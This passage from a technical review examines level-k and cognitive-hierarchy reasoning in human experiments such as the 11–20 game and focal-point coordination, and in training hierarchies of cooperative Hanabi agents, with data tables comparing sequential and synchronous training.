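Level 0 here ignores the other player and asks for 20, the largest amount available, rather than choosing at random. Level 1 asks for 19 to undercut it, level 2 asks for 18, and so on. Level 1 would still ask for 19 if level 0 chose at random. Every request except 20 would then earn the bonus one time in ten, which adds 2 shekels on average, and 19 is the highest of those requests. Level 2 doesn't need to be certain about its partner either. If everyone asks for 19 or 20, asking for 18 is best as soon as more than 52.5% ask for 19. Choices in this game are therefore easier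 to interpret than choices in the guessing game, where a small change in beliefs changes the best number.

Economics students at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory played one of three versions of the game. In the second version, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11. In the third, asking for 20 pays 20 and any other request pays 17 plus the bonus if the player earns it, so steps after the first cost nothing.

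| Request | Level | Basic version (108 players) | 20 can earn the bonus (72 players) | Equal cost (53 players) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 47% | 40% |
| 18 | 2 | 30% | 22% | 21% |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 10% | 9% |
| 16 | 4 | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| 11–15 | 5 or more | 14% | 3% | 12% |

In the basic version, 74% of players asked for 17, 18 or 19. Almost all of them described reasoning in steps when they explained their choice in writing afterward, though only 77% of those who asked for 17 did. People who asked for less than 17 often said they were guessing. Only one person explained a request for 16 by four steps of reasoning, and nobody explained a lower request by five or more. So most of the 20% whose requests matched level 4 or above did not reason that many steps.

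The Poisson cognitive hierarchy fits the basic version best with $\tau = 2.36$, well above the usual 1.5. Under that model, a request for 17 is less informative about a player's level, because everyone from level 3 upward asks for 17.

Reasoning too many steps would have reduced a player's earnings. Asking for 17 earned 23 shekels on average against the requests people actually made, and asking for 16 earned 22.4. Asking for 15, which takes one more step, earned only 16.2, less than the 20 a player could have had without any reasoning.

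The differences between versions are a bigger problem for anyone who wants a single number for human depth. Among players who asked for 17 to 19, the average depth was about 2.3 in the basic version and 1.5 in the version in which 20 can earn the bonus. The extra rule hardly ever applies, since almost nobody asks for 11. Arad and Rubinstein suggest that it makes 20 more attractive, so players expect more people to choose 20 and stop after one step themselves. As a result, the best request moved from 17 to 18.

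Lindner and Sutter, in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, also found that people reasoned to a limited depth and learned little when they repeated the game. Under time pressure, choices moved closer to the equilibrium, in which half of all requests are for 15 or 16. Converting those choices into levels would suggest that people think more steps ahead when hurried. Lindner and Sutter instead explain the shift by suggesting that time pressure makes people rely on intuition and makes the higher amounts less attractive.

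### Is depth a personal trait?

If each person had a fixed depth, an agent could measure a new partner's depth with a short test and then play accordingly. Georganas and colleagues tested whether depth is fixed with 116 students at Ohio State University. The students played six two-person guessing games and four "undercutting games", which resemble the 11–20 game. In the simplest undercutting game, two players each pick a number from 1 to 7. A pick of 4 beats anything higher, and a pick of 1, 2 or 3 beats only the number just above it. The winner takes $10 from the loser. The best pick against a level-0 player, who picks at random, is 4, so level 1 picks 4, level 2 picks 3, level 3 picks 2 and anyone deeper picks 1.

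Players reasoned at a fairly stable depth across the undercutting games. A player's levels in two of these games matched 58% of the time, compared with 26% if levels were drawn at random from the overall distribution. In the guessing games, they matched 35% of the time, barely more than the 31% expected by chance. A player's level in an undercutting game had no positive relationship to their level in a guessing game, with the two matching 27% of the time, compared with 29% by chance.

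Even the ranking of players did not carry over between the two families of games. The researchers gave each player one level for the undercutting games and another for the guessing games, then compared players in pairs. The player with the higher level in the undercutting games had the lower level in the guessing games in 25% of pairs, and the higher level again in 23%. In the remaining pairs, the two players tied in at least one family. Tests of intelligence, memory and the ability to read emotions from people's eyes mostly did not predict levels.

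Some of this instability is probably measurement error. Most guesses matched no level exactly, so the researchers assigned the nearest one, and a slightly different guess could have produced a different level. Other studies have found more consistency. In Stahl and Wilson's 1995 experiment, 35 of 48 people counted as stable, but the test only required a 15% probability that a person's type in three games was the same as in the other nine. Georganas and colleagues mention a series of 22 games in which people's average level in the first half explained 37% of the variation in the second half.

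Their explanation is that people have several rules of thumb, and reasoning in steps is only one of them. A game that makes undercutting obvious prompts people to reason in steps, while a game with two ranges and two multipliers may prompt them to use a different rule. If so, a person's level in a laboratory game is a poor predictor of how they will play Hanabi, and an agent has to judge its partner from play in Hanabi itself.

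### What people expect of their opponents

A player who makes a level-2 choice may be able to take a third step but think it would be wasted on this partner. Georganas and colleagues model each player as having both a capacity, which is the deepest level the player could reach in a given game, and a level actually used, which can be lower and depends on the opponent. Arad and Rubinstein similarly think that their players stopped at three steps because they didn't expect anyone else to take more than two.

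People respond to what they know about an opponent. In an experiment by Agranov and colleagues, players of the guessing game chose lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates. Georganas and colleagues had each person play every game against a random opponent, against the top scorer on the tests and against the lowest scorer. Some players changed their choice against the top scorer, but neither their own scores nor their levels predicted which players would.

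An artificial agent's partner usually knows that the agent is not a person. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, tested whether this changes how people play. In April 2024, 72 students played a three-person guessing game with a target of two-thirds of the average, once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 against other students and 23 against the language models. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by 18 points on average, and much of the difference came from students who switched to 0.

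The change came mainly from the strongest reasoners, about 17% of the group, who had passed several checks on their understanding of the game. Students who wrote 0 cited the models' reasoning ability and, to the researchers' surprise, willingness to cooperate. If all three players write 0, they share the prize, so a low guess can reflect a hope for cooperation as well as a belief that the other players reason deeply.

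Both models in fact guessed 50, which is level-0 play in Nagel's terms. The students' mistake did not hurt their results, because any lower number wins against two guesses of 50. In a cooperative game, the same mistake could hurt the team's results, because a person who overestimates an agent's depth of reasoning may read a meaning into a hint that isn't there.

One weakness of the experiment is that everyone played against the language models only after several guessing games against people and a task in which they predicted other players' choices. Camerer and colleagues observed that asking people for such predictions sometimes makes them think further, so practice may explain part of the drop. The experiment also used ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, and people's expectations of AI have probably risen since then.

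### Predicting behavior in new games

Estimates of human depth are useful for training only if they carry over to games outside the experiment. Manning and Horton (2026) tested this in *General Social Agents*. They created 883,320 games by varying features of the 11–20 game, such as the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the way the money is shared. Some are cooperative, and in others one player's gain is the other's loss. They drew 1,500 games at random and had 4,500 people play one game each.

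The method the researchers were testing uses a language model, GPT-4o, as a stand-in for people. They wrote instructions describing different degrees of strategic reasoning and adjusted how often each was used until the model's choices resembled those of Arad and Rubinstein's students. In the average new game, the resulting mixture, with no further adjustment, gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did, 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy of Camerer and colleagues did, and 1.38 times as much as equilibrium did.

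The cognitive hierarchy therefore seems to have predicted slightly worse than equilibrium in games derived from one designed to bring out level-k reasoning. This counts against the standard formula, but not necessarily against the idea that people reason to different depths, because the method that predicted best also mixed reasoning depths. The formula may have done worse because it always starts from a random level 0, while a language model can predict what a naive person would do in each game.

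Measuring depth in language models cannot replace human experiments. CHBench, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, reports a depth for each model, but this only summarizes the model's choices, which depend heavily on the setup. When GPT-4o could first discuss the game with another copy of itself, its mean depth under the cognitive hierarchy fell from 1.25 to 0.69. When Qwen-max could see the previous rounds, its mean depth rose from 0.44 to 1.23. These values have no established link to those of any human population, and Manning and Horton had to fit their mixture to human choices before it predicted people well. The models in CHBench are also well behind current ones, so the numbers are dated even as measurements of AI.

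### Games with conflicting interests

Most of the evidence on how many steps people take comes from games that they play once, or without feedback, and in which their interests conflict. Players in Nagel's game compete for one prize. In the undercutting games, the loser pays the winner $10. The conflict is weaker in the 11–20 game, where undercutting the other player doesn't reduce what they receive, but the two players still can't both earn the bonus.

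Players do best in these games by being exactly one step ahead of the others. In Hanabi, a player who is a step ahead of their partner may give a hint that the partner misreads, and then both lose. People who share a score therefore have a reason to keep their play simple enough to be understood, even if they can reason further. They also have a reason to look for meaning in what their partner does, which could lead them to reason through more steps. None of these experiments shows which effect is stronger.

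A Hanabi player also has to work out what a hint reveals about the intentions of someone who sees different cards. The nearest laboratory equivalent is a signaling game, in which one player knows something that the other must infer from the first player's action. Camerer and colleagues mention unpublished estimates of $\tau$ below 1 for such games, and suggest that updating beliefs about the other player takes up memory needed for further steps of reasoning. If $\tau$ is also below 1 in Hanabi, partners at levels 1 and 2 cover most of what ordinary players do, and a default $\tau$ of 1.5 is too high.

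## What the player at level 0 does

Reasoning steps are counted from level 0, and changing how the level 0 player behaves can change what the player at every higher level does. Most experiments on human depth of reasoning assume that level 0 chooses at random. A level 0 player can also favor whatever stands out, follow a fixed convention, or imitate real people. A game with only three options shows how much this choice matters.

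### Matching on one of three options

Two players each choose A, B or C without seeing the other's choice. Both score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

If level 0 chooses at random, every option gives level 1 an expected score of 1/3, so no level settles on one, just as with the ten equal levers. A cognitive hierarchy doesn't help, because a mixture of random players is still random.

Now suppose level 0 slightly favors A, choosing it with probability $1/3 + \varepsilon$ and each of the others with probability $1/3 - \varepsilon/2$. However small $\varepsilon$ is, A becomes level 1's only best response, and every higher level also chooses A in both models. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, level 0 chooses A only 34.3% of the time, but levels 1 and 2 score a perfect 1 together. If another laboratory's level 0 favors B by the same amount, all of its higher levels choose B, and players from level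 1 upward in the two hierarchies score 0 with each other.

Errors weaken this effect. Suppose every level chooses by the logit rule with precision $\lambda$ and knows how noisy the level below is. Level 1 then chooses A with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2e^{-1.5\lambda\varepsilon}} \approx \frac{1}{3} + \frac{\lambda}{3}\,\varepsilon,$$

where the approximation holds for small $\varepsilon$. Each level multiplies the lean by about $\lambda/3$, so it fades if $\lambda$ is below 3 and grows if $\lambda$ is above 3. With $\lambda = 20$ and the same one-point lean, levels 1, 2 and 3 choose A about 40%, 80% and 100% of the time. With $\lambda = 5$ they choose it 35%, 36% and 38% of the time. If people take only one or two noisy steps, a slight lean at level 0 can't explain why they coordinate well.

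A difference in payoff can break the tie between the options, as a lean in level 0 does. If matching on C pays 1.1 and matching on either of the others pays 1, then against a uniformly random level 0, level 1 expects 0.367 from C and 0.333 from each of the others, so every level from 1 upward chooses C. If level 0 leans toward A, level 1 chooses A only if $1/3 + \varepsilon > 1.1\,(1/3 - \varepsilon/2)$, which means that level 0 must choose A more than about 35.5% of the time. Above that, every level from 1 upward chooses A, even though matching on C pays more.

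If the payoff for C is 0.9 instead, players at every level above a random level 0 avoid it, as in the lever game. Pairs then average 0.5, when they could get 0.9 by both choosing C.

In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) tested close equivalents of both versions with 126 students at the University of Trento. The students saw three circles of the same color and earned money only if they chose the same one as their partner. Two circles paid €10 to each player. When the third paid €11, 96.0% of students chose it, compared with 13.5% when it paid €9.

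Two of these students, paired at random in the second version, would have earned about €4 each on average. An agent that reasoned its way to the €9 circle would have matched them only 13.5% of the time and earned about €1.20, while one that picked a €10 circle at random would have earned about €4.30. The agents that Hu and colleagues trained to take the lower-paying lever would also often fail to match partners like these, though the case for the odd option is stronger, and perhaps easier to see, in the lever game, which has nine identical alternatives instead of two.

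### Four starting players

A level 0 player that acts at random requires the fewest assumptions. Cui and colleagues chose it for Hanabi partly because it doesn't favor any of several interchangeable options. In the matching game, however, this leaves level 1 with no reason to choose one option over another.

Random partners also make level 1 cautious. In a bank run example from the survey by Crawford and colleagues, investors who stay earn 1 if enough others stay and lose 10 otherwise, while those who withdraw earn 0. With two investors, staying against a random partner loses 4.5 on average. Level 1 therefore withdraws, and so does every level above it, although both investors would be better off if both stayed.

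A hide-and-seek game led economists to use a level 0 that favors salient options, meaning those that stand out. One player hides a prize in one of four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A and A, and the other opens one box. In equilibrium both players choose each box 25% of the time, and a random level 0 leads to the same prediction. In six experiments by Rubinstein and Tversky, hiders chose the inner A box 37% of the time and seekers opened it 46% of the time.

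Crawford and Iriberri, in *Fatal Attraction* (2007), explain this with a level 0 that favors the B box and the two end boxes. A level-1 hider expects the seeker to look in those boxes and so chooses the inner A box. A level-2 seeker anticipates this and looks there. In the best fit, no players are at level 0, and 19%, 32%, 24% and 25% are at levels 1, 2, 3 and 4. The model also fits the opening rounds of a card game with similar incentives when the shares stay the same and level 0 favors the ace and the joker.

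The model's weak point is its account of what is salient. Crawford and Iriberri estimated salience from the choices they wanted to explain, and found to their surprise that the end boxes were more salient than the B. Wolff (2017), in *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, measured salience directly in four experiments, but the model did not explain how people played under any of the four measures. Faillo and colleagues also cite work by Hargreaves Heap and others, who tested a level 0 that favors the odd one out, as results from coordination games suggest it should, and found that it poorly predicted how people played other games. A salience-based level 0 may therefore need new evidence for every game.

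Level 0 can be a fixed convention, such as "always B" in the matching game. Every higher level then also plays B, which scores 1 with anyone who knows the convention and 0 with anyone who prefers another option. This choice suits a designer who knows what the partners have learned.

An imitation of people is a different kind of level 0, because the people it imitates already reason about each other. The agent that Carroll and colleagues trained with a human model in Overcooked amounts to level 1 of such a hierarchy. Results from Nagel's guessing game suggest stopping at level 1. If level 0 imitates her students, who guessed 37.2 on average, level 1 guesses two-thirds of that, 24.8, which is almost exactly the winning number. Level 2 guesses 16.5, which is much further off because it responds to the level-1 agent instead of to real people. Cui and colleagues add that imitation needs plenty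 of human data and doesn't reveal the principles behind the coordination it copies.

In later work, Wright and Leyton-Brown kept the hierarchy but fitted level 0 to data from many games, as a weighted combination of simple features of each action, such as the fairness of the outcomes it can lead to. This predicted people's choices much better than a random level 0 did. The features can be computed from any payoff table, so the fitted weights can also be used in new games. But options with the same payoffs have the same features, so breaking the tie between A, B and C would still require using their names, positions or colors.

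### When focal points fail

People are good at using such details. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea of a *focal point*, an option that stands out to both players and that each chooses because they expect the other to choose it. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested how well focal points work when the players' interests differ slightly.

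In one game run by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, students at the University of Chicago chose between the Sears Tower, a famous local landmark, and the AT&T Building. The instructions asked each student to imagine being randomly matched with another student. When both buildings paid the same, the students coordinated well on the Sears Tower. When one player would earn slightly more at one building and the other player slightly more at the other, they coordinated no better than if they had chosen at random.

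A level-k model can produce this collapse if level 0 looks first for its own highest payoff and uses the label only to break ties. With equal payoffs, level 0 chooses the Sears Tower and everyone follows. Now suppose that meeting at the Sears Tower pays the first player 10 and the second 11, and that the AT&T Building reverses these amounts:

- At level 0, the first player chooses the AT&T Building and the second chooses the Sears Tower.
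- At level 1, each expects the other to do this and goes where the other's level 0 would go, so they swap buildings.
- At level 2 they swap back, and so on.

Two players at the same level always fail to coordinate. If a share $a$ of the players in each role is at odd levels, a random pair coordinates with probability $2a(1-a)$, which is at most 1/2. The size of the payoff difference doesn't matter, because in the model any difference, even one cent, overrides the label.

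That is probably too strict. Faillo and colleagues describe bargaining experiments by Isoni and others that had the same underlying payoffs. Conflicts of interest reduced coordination in those experiments too, but players still coordinated clearly better than chance.

### "What should we do?"

The main alternative to a hierarchy is *team reasoning*. Each player starts by asking "what should we do?" rather than by predicting the partner, works out which pair of choices is best for the two of them together, and carries out their own part. If two options are indistinguishable, the pair can't reliably agree on one, so a team reasoner treats the choice between them as a coin flip. Given two indistinguishable €10 circles and one €9 circle, the right answer is therefore the €9 circle, which gives each player €9 for sure, while picking at random between the €10 circles gives each €5 on average.

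*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments that compare team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy. A typical game had four options that paid each player 10 and one that paid each player 9, and no option's label made it stand out. Team reasoners should choose the 9, while players at level 1 or above should avoid it if level 0 chooses at random.

In Amsterdam, large majorities chose the 9. In Nottingham, people chose all five options about equally often, which neither theory predicts. The difference probably comes from the other games they played. Both groups played games in which every option paid the same, and in Amsterdam the labels in those games made one option the odd one out. This may have taught people there to look for the unique option. If so, an agent can't assume that a person will solve the same coordination problem the same way after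 playing different games.

Faillo and colleagues then examined which payoffs lead people toward each kind of reasoning. Each student played 18 games without feedback and was paid for one chosen at random. In every game, two circles mirrored each other and the third was the odd one out. The researchers rotated the display between three layouts to check whether people were coordinating on positions, and they mostly weren't. When the mirrored circles were at left and right, 62.8% of choices between them went to the left one, which gives a 53% chance of a match. Choosing by position would beat the €9 circle only if each player picked the same side about 95% of the time.

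In the six games below, team reasoners should always choose the odd circle. If level 0 chooses at random, players at level 1 or above should choose it only in the last game.

| Payoffs in the mirrored circles | Payoffs in the odd circle | Chose the odd circle |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (8, 7) | 1.6% |
| (10, 10) and (10, 10) | (9, 9) | 13.5% |
| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (8, 8) | 43.7% |
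| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (9, 9) | 69.0% |
| (11, 9) and (9, 11) | (10, 10) | 88.9% |
| (10, 10) and (10, 10) | (11, 11) | 96.0% |

People chose the odd circle more often when it paid both players equally, and less often when both would have earned more by matching on either of the other circles. The share choosing it differed from one-third in the direction team reasoning predicts in 11 of the 18 games, and in the direction level-k predicts in 12. Both predictions failed in two games.

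Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich had found a similar pattern with slices of a pie, two of one color and one of another. When the differently colored slice paid (5, 5) and the others paid (6, 5) and (5, 6), 90% chose it, which team reasoning predicts but their level-k model does not. When it paid (7, 5) and the others paid (6, 7) and (7, 6), only 7% chose it. People seem to stop thinking as a team when the split is unequal.

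### Can a different level 0 explain it?

These results raise the possibility that people often coordinate without best-responding to a less thoughtful partner. If so, adding levels to a hierarchy wouldn't make an agent play more like them.

Defenders of the hierarchy can reply that a salience-based level 0 reproduces much of the same behavior as team reasoning. In the matching game, if level 0 leans toward A, every exact best-responder chooses A. Team reasoners who notice that only A has a distinctive label also choose A, so success in coordinating with labels doesn't favor either account.

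The reply can also explain why players choose the odd circle. A level-1 player prefers a €9 circle to two €10 circles if level 0 chooses it more than 5/14 of the time, or 35.7%. But the same threshold applies when the other circles pay (10, 9) and (9, 10), because each player's best alternative is still worth 10. In the first game, 13.5% of the students chose the odd circle, compared with 69.0% in the second. To fit both results, level 0 must choose the odd circle less often than the threshold in the first game and more often in the second. Perhaps an equal split stands out more when it is the only one. But then level 0 is responding to how an outcome treats the pair, which is close to team reasoning. Faillo and colleagues argue that a level 0 this flexible would make level-k theory trivial.

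Changing the players' preferences doesn't make a random level 0 plausible either. A level-1 player who chose (9, 9) in the second game out of dislike for inequality would have to prefer 9 each to 10 for themselves and 9 for their partner, giving up money just to avoid being ahead.

A better test measures level 0 separately. Bardsley and colleagues asked people to "just pick" an option when every choice led to the same reward and there was nobody to match. If people pick one kind of label in that task but coordinate on another, they can't simply be best-responding to what a thoughtless person would pick. Some evidence suggests that this happens. A single label with negative associations often works well as a focal point, even though people who are just picking would presumably choose a smiling face over a sad one. Crawford and colleagues dispute that the picking data favor team reasoning.

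*Focal Points Revisited* (2017), by Bardsley and Ule, provides another test, using games in which players can earn something even when their choices don't match. As in the bank run, a best response to a random partner leads away from the outcome that is best for both players. Unlike the investors, the two players have exactly the same interests. The results favored team reasoning. They are strong evidence against a random level 0, but weaker evidence against a level 0 that favors the best joint outcome.

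Coordination, however, drops sharply when the players' payoffs differ slightly, and this fits a hierarchy better than team reasoning. A team reasoner who can use the Sears Tower as a meeting place when payoffs are equal should still be able to do so when they are slightly unequal.

Most of the students in Trento acted like team reasoners in some games and like level-k reasoners in others. Under 10% at most may have used team reasoning throughout. An agent probably couldn't identify its partner's type from a few games.

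Faillo and colleagues mention a compromise that could explain the main patterns in their data. Naive team reasoners choose whichever joint outcome looks best and overlook how hard it is to agree on one of two identical options. Sophisticated ones see the difficulty but also expect to meet naive partners, so they avoid the €9 circle as well. This is again a short hierarchy, with a cooperative but shortsighted player at the bottom. The compromise doesn't explain why conflicts of interest weaken focal points, but that matters less in Hanabi and Overcooked, where partners share one score. For such games, a naive team reasoner may be a more realistic level 0 than a player who moves at random.

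## Training a hierarchy of partners in Hanabi

In 2020, level-k agents for Hanabi scored about 6 points with partners from other training runs, and a year later they scored about 22. Both hierarchies had the same level 0, a player that picks randomly among the legal moves, but researchers changed how they trained the levels above it.

### The first attempt

While developing other-play, Hu and colleagues also trained a level-k hierarchy with ten levels and a cognitive hierarchy with five, running each three times. They trained each level until it stopped improving, then froze it and started the next. A random partner almost always loses all three lives, which would normally reduce the score to 0 and leave level 1 with very little to learn from, so they changed the reward to let teams keep their points.

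Neither the level-k hierarchy nor the cognitive hierarchy worked. The level-k agents' average cross-play scores rose and fell between levels, with 2.99 at level 3, 1.71 at level 4, 6.14 at level 5 and 2.08 at level 6. The best of the ten levels reached only 6.87. In the cognitive hierarchy, level 5 scored 7.22 in self-play and 2.04 in cross-play, so these agents relied on private conventions before they could play the game well. Training the five levels took several days, while an other-play agent reached 23 points in self-play in under 20 hours on the same hardware.

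Scores may alternate between levels because giving hints and using them depend on each other. A random partner ignores hints, so level 1 has no reason to give good ones, but it can learn to use the facts in the hints it receives. Level 2 has a partner who uses hints, so it learns to give them, though it rarely receives good ones. Level 3 receives good hints and can learn to rely on them. If each level mostly learns whatever its partner responds to, odd levels could end up better at using hints and even levels better at giving them. This would explain the alternation, but not why the odd levels scored higher.

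The lever problem, which Hu and colleagues pointed to in hindsight, is probably not the whole explanation. Hanabi is an easier test than the lever problem because even a random player's hint reveals a fact that a level-1 player can use.

In another experiment in the same appendix, Hu and colleagues trained two populations of four agents, with all the agents in a population learning at once and constantly swapping partners. Agents from different populations averaged about 20 points when paired. The researchers were not impressed, because the agents seldom gave color hints and the two populations used those hints differently. The experiment looks more interesting now because it was the only one of the three in which an agent's partners kept changing while it learned.

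### Five levels at once

Cui and colleagues presented the second attempt at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2021. Each level above 0 is a neural network with a memory of the game so far. It estimates how many more points the team will score after each possible move and picks the highest, apart from some random moves during training. One machine trains each level, playing 6,400 games at a time, and a central server stores the latest copy of every network. The procedure is:

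1. The server creates untrained networks for levels 1 to 5. Level 0 stays random throughout.
2. The machine for level $k$ fetches its own network and the current copy of level $k-1$.
3. It plays games with that partner and adjusts level $k$ toward a best response.
4. After every 50 adjustments, it sends its new network to the server and fetches the newest copy of its partner.

Cui and colleagues train all five levels at the same time for 24 hours, which they call *synchronous* training. For comparison, they also trained a hierarchy in the traditional *sequential* way, giving each level 24 hours with a finished, frozen partner. The total computing time is about the same, but the sequential version takes five days.

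They then added a sixth agent, which trains alongside the others and learns a best response to the whole hierarchy. They call the result SyKLRBR, for synchronous k-level reasoning with a best response. This agent's partners follow Poisson weights with a mean of 1, counted down from the top, so that level $j$ has the weight

$$w_j \propto \frac{1}{(5-j)!}.$$

SyKLRBR plays about 37% of its training games with level 5, 37% with level 4, 18% with level 3, 6% with level 2 and the remaining 2% with levels 0 and 1. The average partner is at about level 4. The agent isn't told which partner it has, so it has a reason to use its memory to work that out during the game. Cui and colleagues intend SyKLRBR to be the agent that plays with unfamiliar partners, and levels 1 to 5 exist mainly to train it.

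### Sequential and synchronous scores

Cui and colleagues trained each hierarchy five times. The table gives average scores with three kinds of partner: the level below from the same run, the level below from a different run, and the same level from a different run.

| Level | Own level below, sequential | Own level below, synchronous | Other run's level below, sequential | Other run's level below, synchronous | Cross-play at same level, sequential | Cross-play at same level, synchronous |
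|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 3.82 | 4.55 |
| 2 | 6.66 | 9.95 | 7.15 | 9.81 | 10.08 | 15.67 |
| 3 | 17.99 | 19.27 | 12.62 | 18.85 | 13.10 | 20.67 |
| 4 | 21.41 | 22.61 | 15.48 | 22.45 | 14.18 | 21.05 |
| 5 | 22.77 | 23.47 | 17.04 | 23.16 | 17.17 | 22.14 |

A sequential level-5 agent loses 5.7 points when its level-4 partner comes from another run. A synchronous one loses 0.3.

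The usual test for private conventions, which compares self-play with cross-play, would not have detected this. Sequential level-5 agents score 16.97 in self-play and 17.17 in cross-play, which looks like perfect consistency between runs. But a level-5 agent's private conventions are with the level-4 agent from its own run, and a copy of itself plays the level-4 part no better than a level-5 agent from another run does. Private conventions in a hierarchy show up when an agent's score with the lower level from its own run is compared with its score with the lower level from another run.

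The sequential hierarchy still scored far higher than the one from 2020, with 17.17 at level 5 compared with 6.14. About 11 of the 16 points gained in cross-play therefore came without synchronous training. Cui and colleagues partly credit modern engineering. Their system used a different network and generated games much faster, but they didn't test these changes separately, so it's unclear which mattered most.

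Lost games account for most of the difference between the two versions at level 5. With the level-4 partner from their own run, both kinds of agent lost all three lives in 0.4% of games. With level-4 partners from other runs, the sequential agents did so in 19.8% of games and the synchronous agents in 0.6%. A lost game scores 0, so if the sequential agents had scored as well as usual in the games they survived, the extra losses alone would account for about 4.4 of the 5.7 points. The 19.8% has an uncertainty of ±18.0 points, so a few very bad pairings probably caused many of the losses.

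Cui and colleagues also found that in more than 90% of these lost games, the agent's network predicted a gain from playing the card that lost the game and a loss from hinting or discarding, both of which were safe. Estimates this wrong suggest that the agent was in a situation it had never encountered in training.

### Why changing partners help

Private conventions can enter a hierarchy in at least two ways. One is through an arbitrary choice between equally good moves, as in the lever game. The other, as Cui and colleagues point out, is that each level practices with the level below but then plays with the level above. A level-4 agent has practiced only in the situations that come up with level 3. If level 5 leads the game into other situations, level 4's reactions are more or less arbitrary, and when level 4 is frozen, level 5 has 24 hours to learn those reactions and build on them.

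A partner that keeps changing is harder to exploit in this way. Cui and colleagues explain this with *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. If a player picks move $a$ with probability $p(a)$, the entropy is $H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$. It is 0 when the player always picks the same move and highest when all moves are equally likely. For a partner that passes through versions $\pi^1, \dots, \pi^T$ during training,

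$$H\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi^t\right) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(\pi^t).$$

The mixture of all versions of a partner is at least as unpredictable as the versions are on average. A partner can be completely predictable at each point in training but still unpredictable over training as a whole.

Ben's green card from earlier is playable with probability 3/10, given only the literal information. An early version of Ann might name the color exactly when such a card is playable, and a later version exactly when it isn't. If Ben trains only with the later version, he learns that a card hinted this way is never playable. If he learns equally from both and can't tell them apart, the hint leaves the probability at 3/10. He then has to rely on grounded information, which he would also share with a stranger.

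Unpredictable partners also expose the agent to more varied situations, so it encounters fewer new ones when it plays with someone else. This effect is strongest early in training, when the networks' estimates are all close to zero and differ little between moves.

Level 5 trains with the latest copy of level 4 and a store of earlier games, but the argument treats it as responding to every past version of level 4 at once. The higher levels also change less toward the end of training. The old versions affect level 5 only as far as its network retains what it learned from them, and the entropy formula can't guarantee that retention.

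Cui and colleagues tested one part of the explanation and found that a changing partner's moves do reveal less about a player's cards. They trained a model to guess a player's hidden cards from everything that player had seen, including the partner's moves. The model's average error, measured as cross-entropy, was 1.58 when the partner was the final version of level 1 and 1.70 when the partner was drawn from ten versions saved during training, with an uncertainty of 0.01 on each figure. If these are natural-log values per card, the difference is like guessing among 5.5 equally likely cards instead of 4.9.

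This effect is modest, and the researchers tested it only at level 1, where hints carry little hidden meaning anyway. The test also doesn't show that the effect makes level 5 rely more on grounded information. The lost games are stronger evidence that synchronous training works, but they don't show whether this is the reason.

(Curiously, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, argue that freezing the lower levels is what prevents private signals, because a frozen partner can't agree to anything new. Their level 0 is a set of hand-designed Overcooked policies, and their proof requires at least two partners at each level, while the sequential Hanabi hierarchy has one. Several frozen partners may do the same job as a single changing one.)

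### Three unfamiliar partners

Agents from separate runs of one program are still close relatives. Cui and colleagues therefore tested their agents with three partners from outside the hierarchy:

- *Rank Bot* is an other-play agent that points out playable cards by their rank. If the red 1 and 2 are on the table and its partner draws the red 3, it names the 3, and it expects the partner to play the card without knowing the color.
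- *Color Bot* would name red in the same situation. Its training included a bonus of 0.25 points for every color hint, followed by another 24 hours without the bonus.
- *Clone Bot* is the human proxy trained on games from Board Game Arena. It makes whatever move it considers most likely for a person.

The next table compares the methods. The three hierarchies are at level 5, and the cognitive hierarchy was also trained synchronously. Off-belief learning, in which agents interpret a partner's past moves as if a lower-level agent had made them, is at its fourth level above a random player.

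| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Color Bot | Rank Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | – | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 14.46 | 16.00 |
| Sequential level-k | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 21.65 | 21.42 | 14.13 | 15.12 | 14.59 |
| Synchronous level-k | 22.29 | 22.14 | 17.21 | 15.90 | 15.86 |
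| SyKLRBR | 23.40 | 23.29 | 17.62 | 17.01 | 16.59 |

(Other-play has no Rank Bot score because Rank Bot is itself an other-play agent.)

Other-play scores 4.6 points higher than the sequential hierarchy in cross-play but 4.5 points lower with Clone Bot. Nearly all other-play agents settle on naming ranks, so they coordinate well with each other but poorly with a partner that names colors. Cross-play doesn't expose this weakness when every run shares the same convention.

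The added best response scores higher than synchronous level 5 in every setting, by 1.15 points in cross-play, 1.11 with Rank Bot, 0.73 with Clone Bot and 0.41 with Color Bot. Some of this gain may come simply from training with several partners instead of one.

Cui and colleagues describe SyKLRBR's score of 16.59 with Clone Bot as the best so far, which was true of the figures they had. They took the 16.00 for off-belief learning from the conference version of Hu and colleagues' paper. In a revised version, Hu and colleagues report 16.76 for the same level. Each score is uncertain by about 0.16, so 16.59 and 16.76 are effectively tied. SyKLRBR has the advantage that it needs only ordinary play of the game, whereas other-play requires knowing in advance which parts of the game are interchangeable, and off-belief learning requires being able to restart the game from invented positions.

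Both papers also report scores of 14.80 and 12.36 for the same sequential agents with the other two bots, but Hu and colleagues give the higher score to Rank Bot, while Cui and colleagues give it to Color Bot. One paper must have swapped its columns. Even if the mistake runs through all of Cui and colleagues' hierarchy results, off-belief learning does better than SyKLRBR with Color Bot and worse with Rank Bot.

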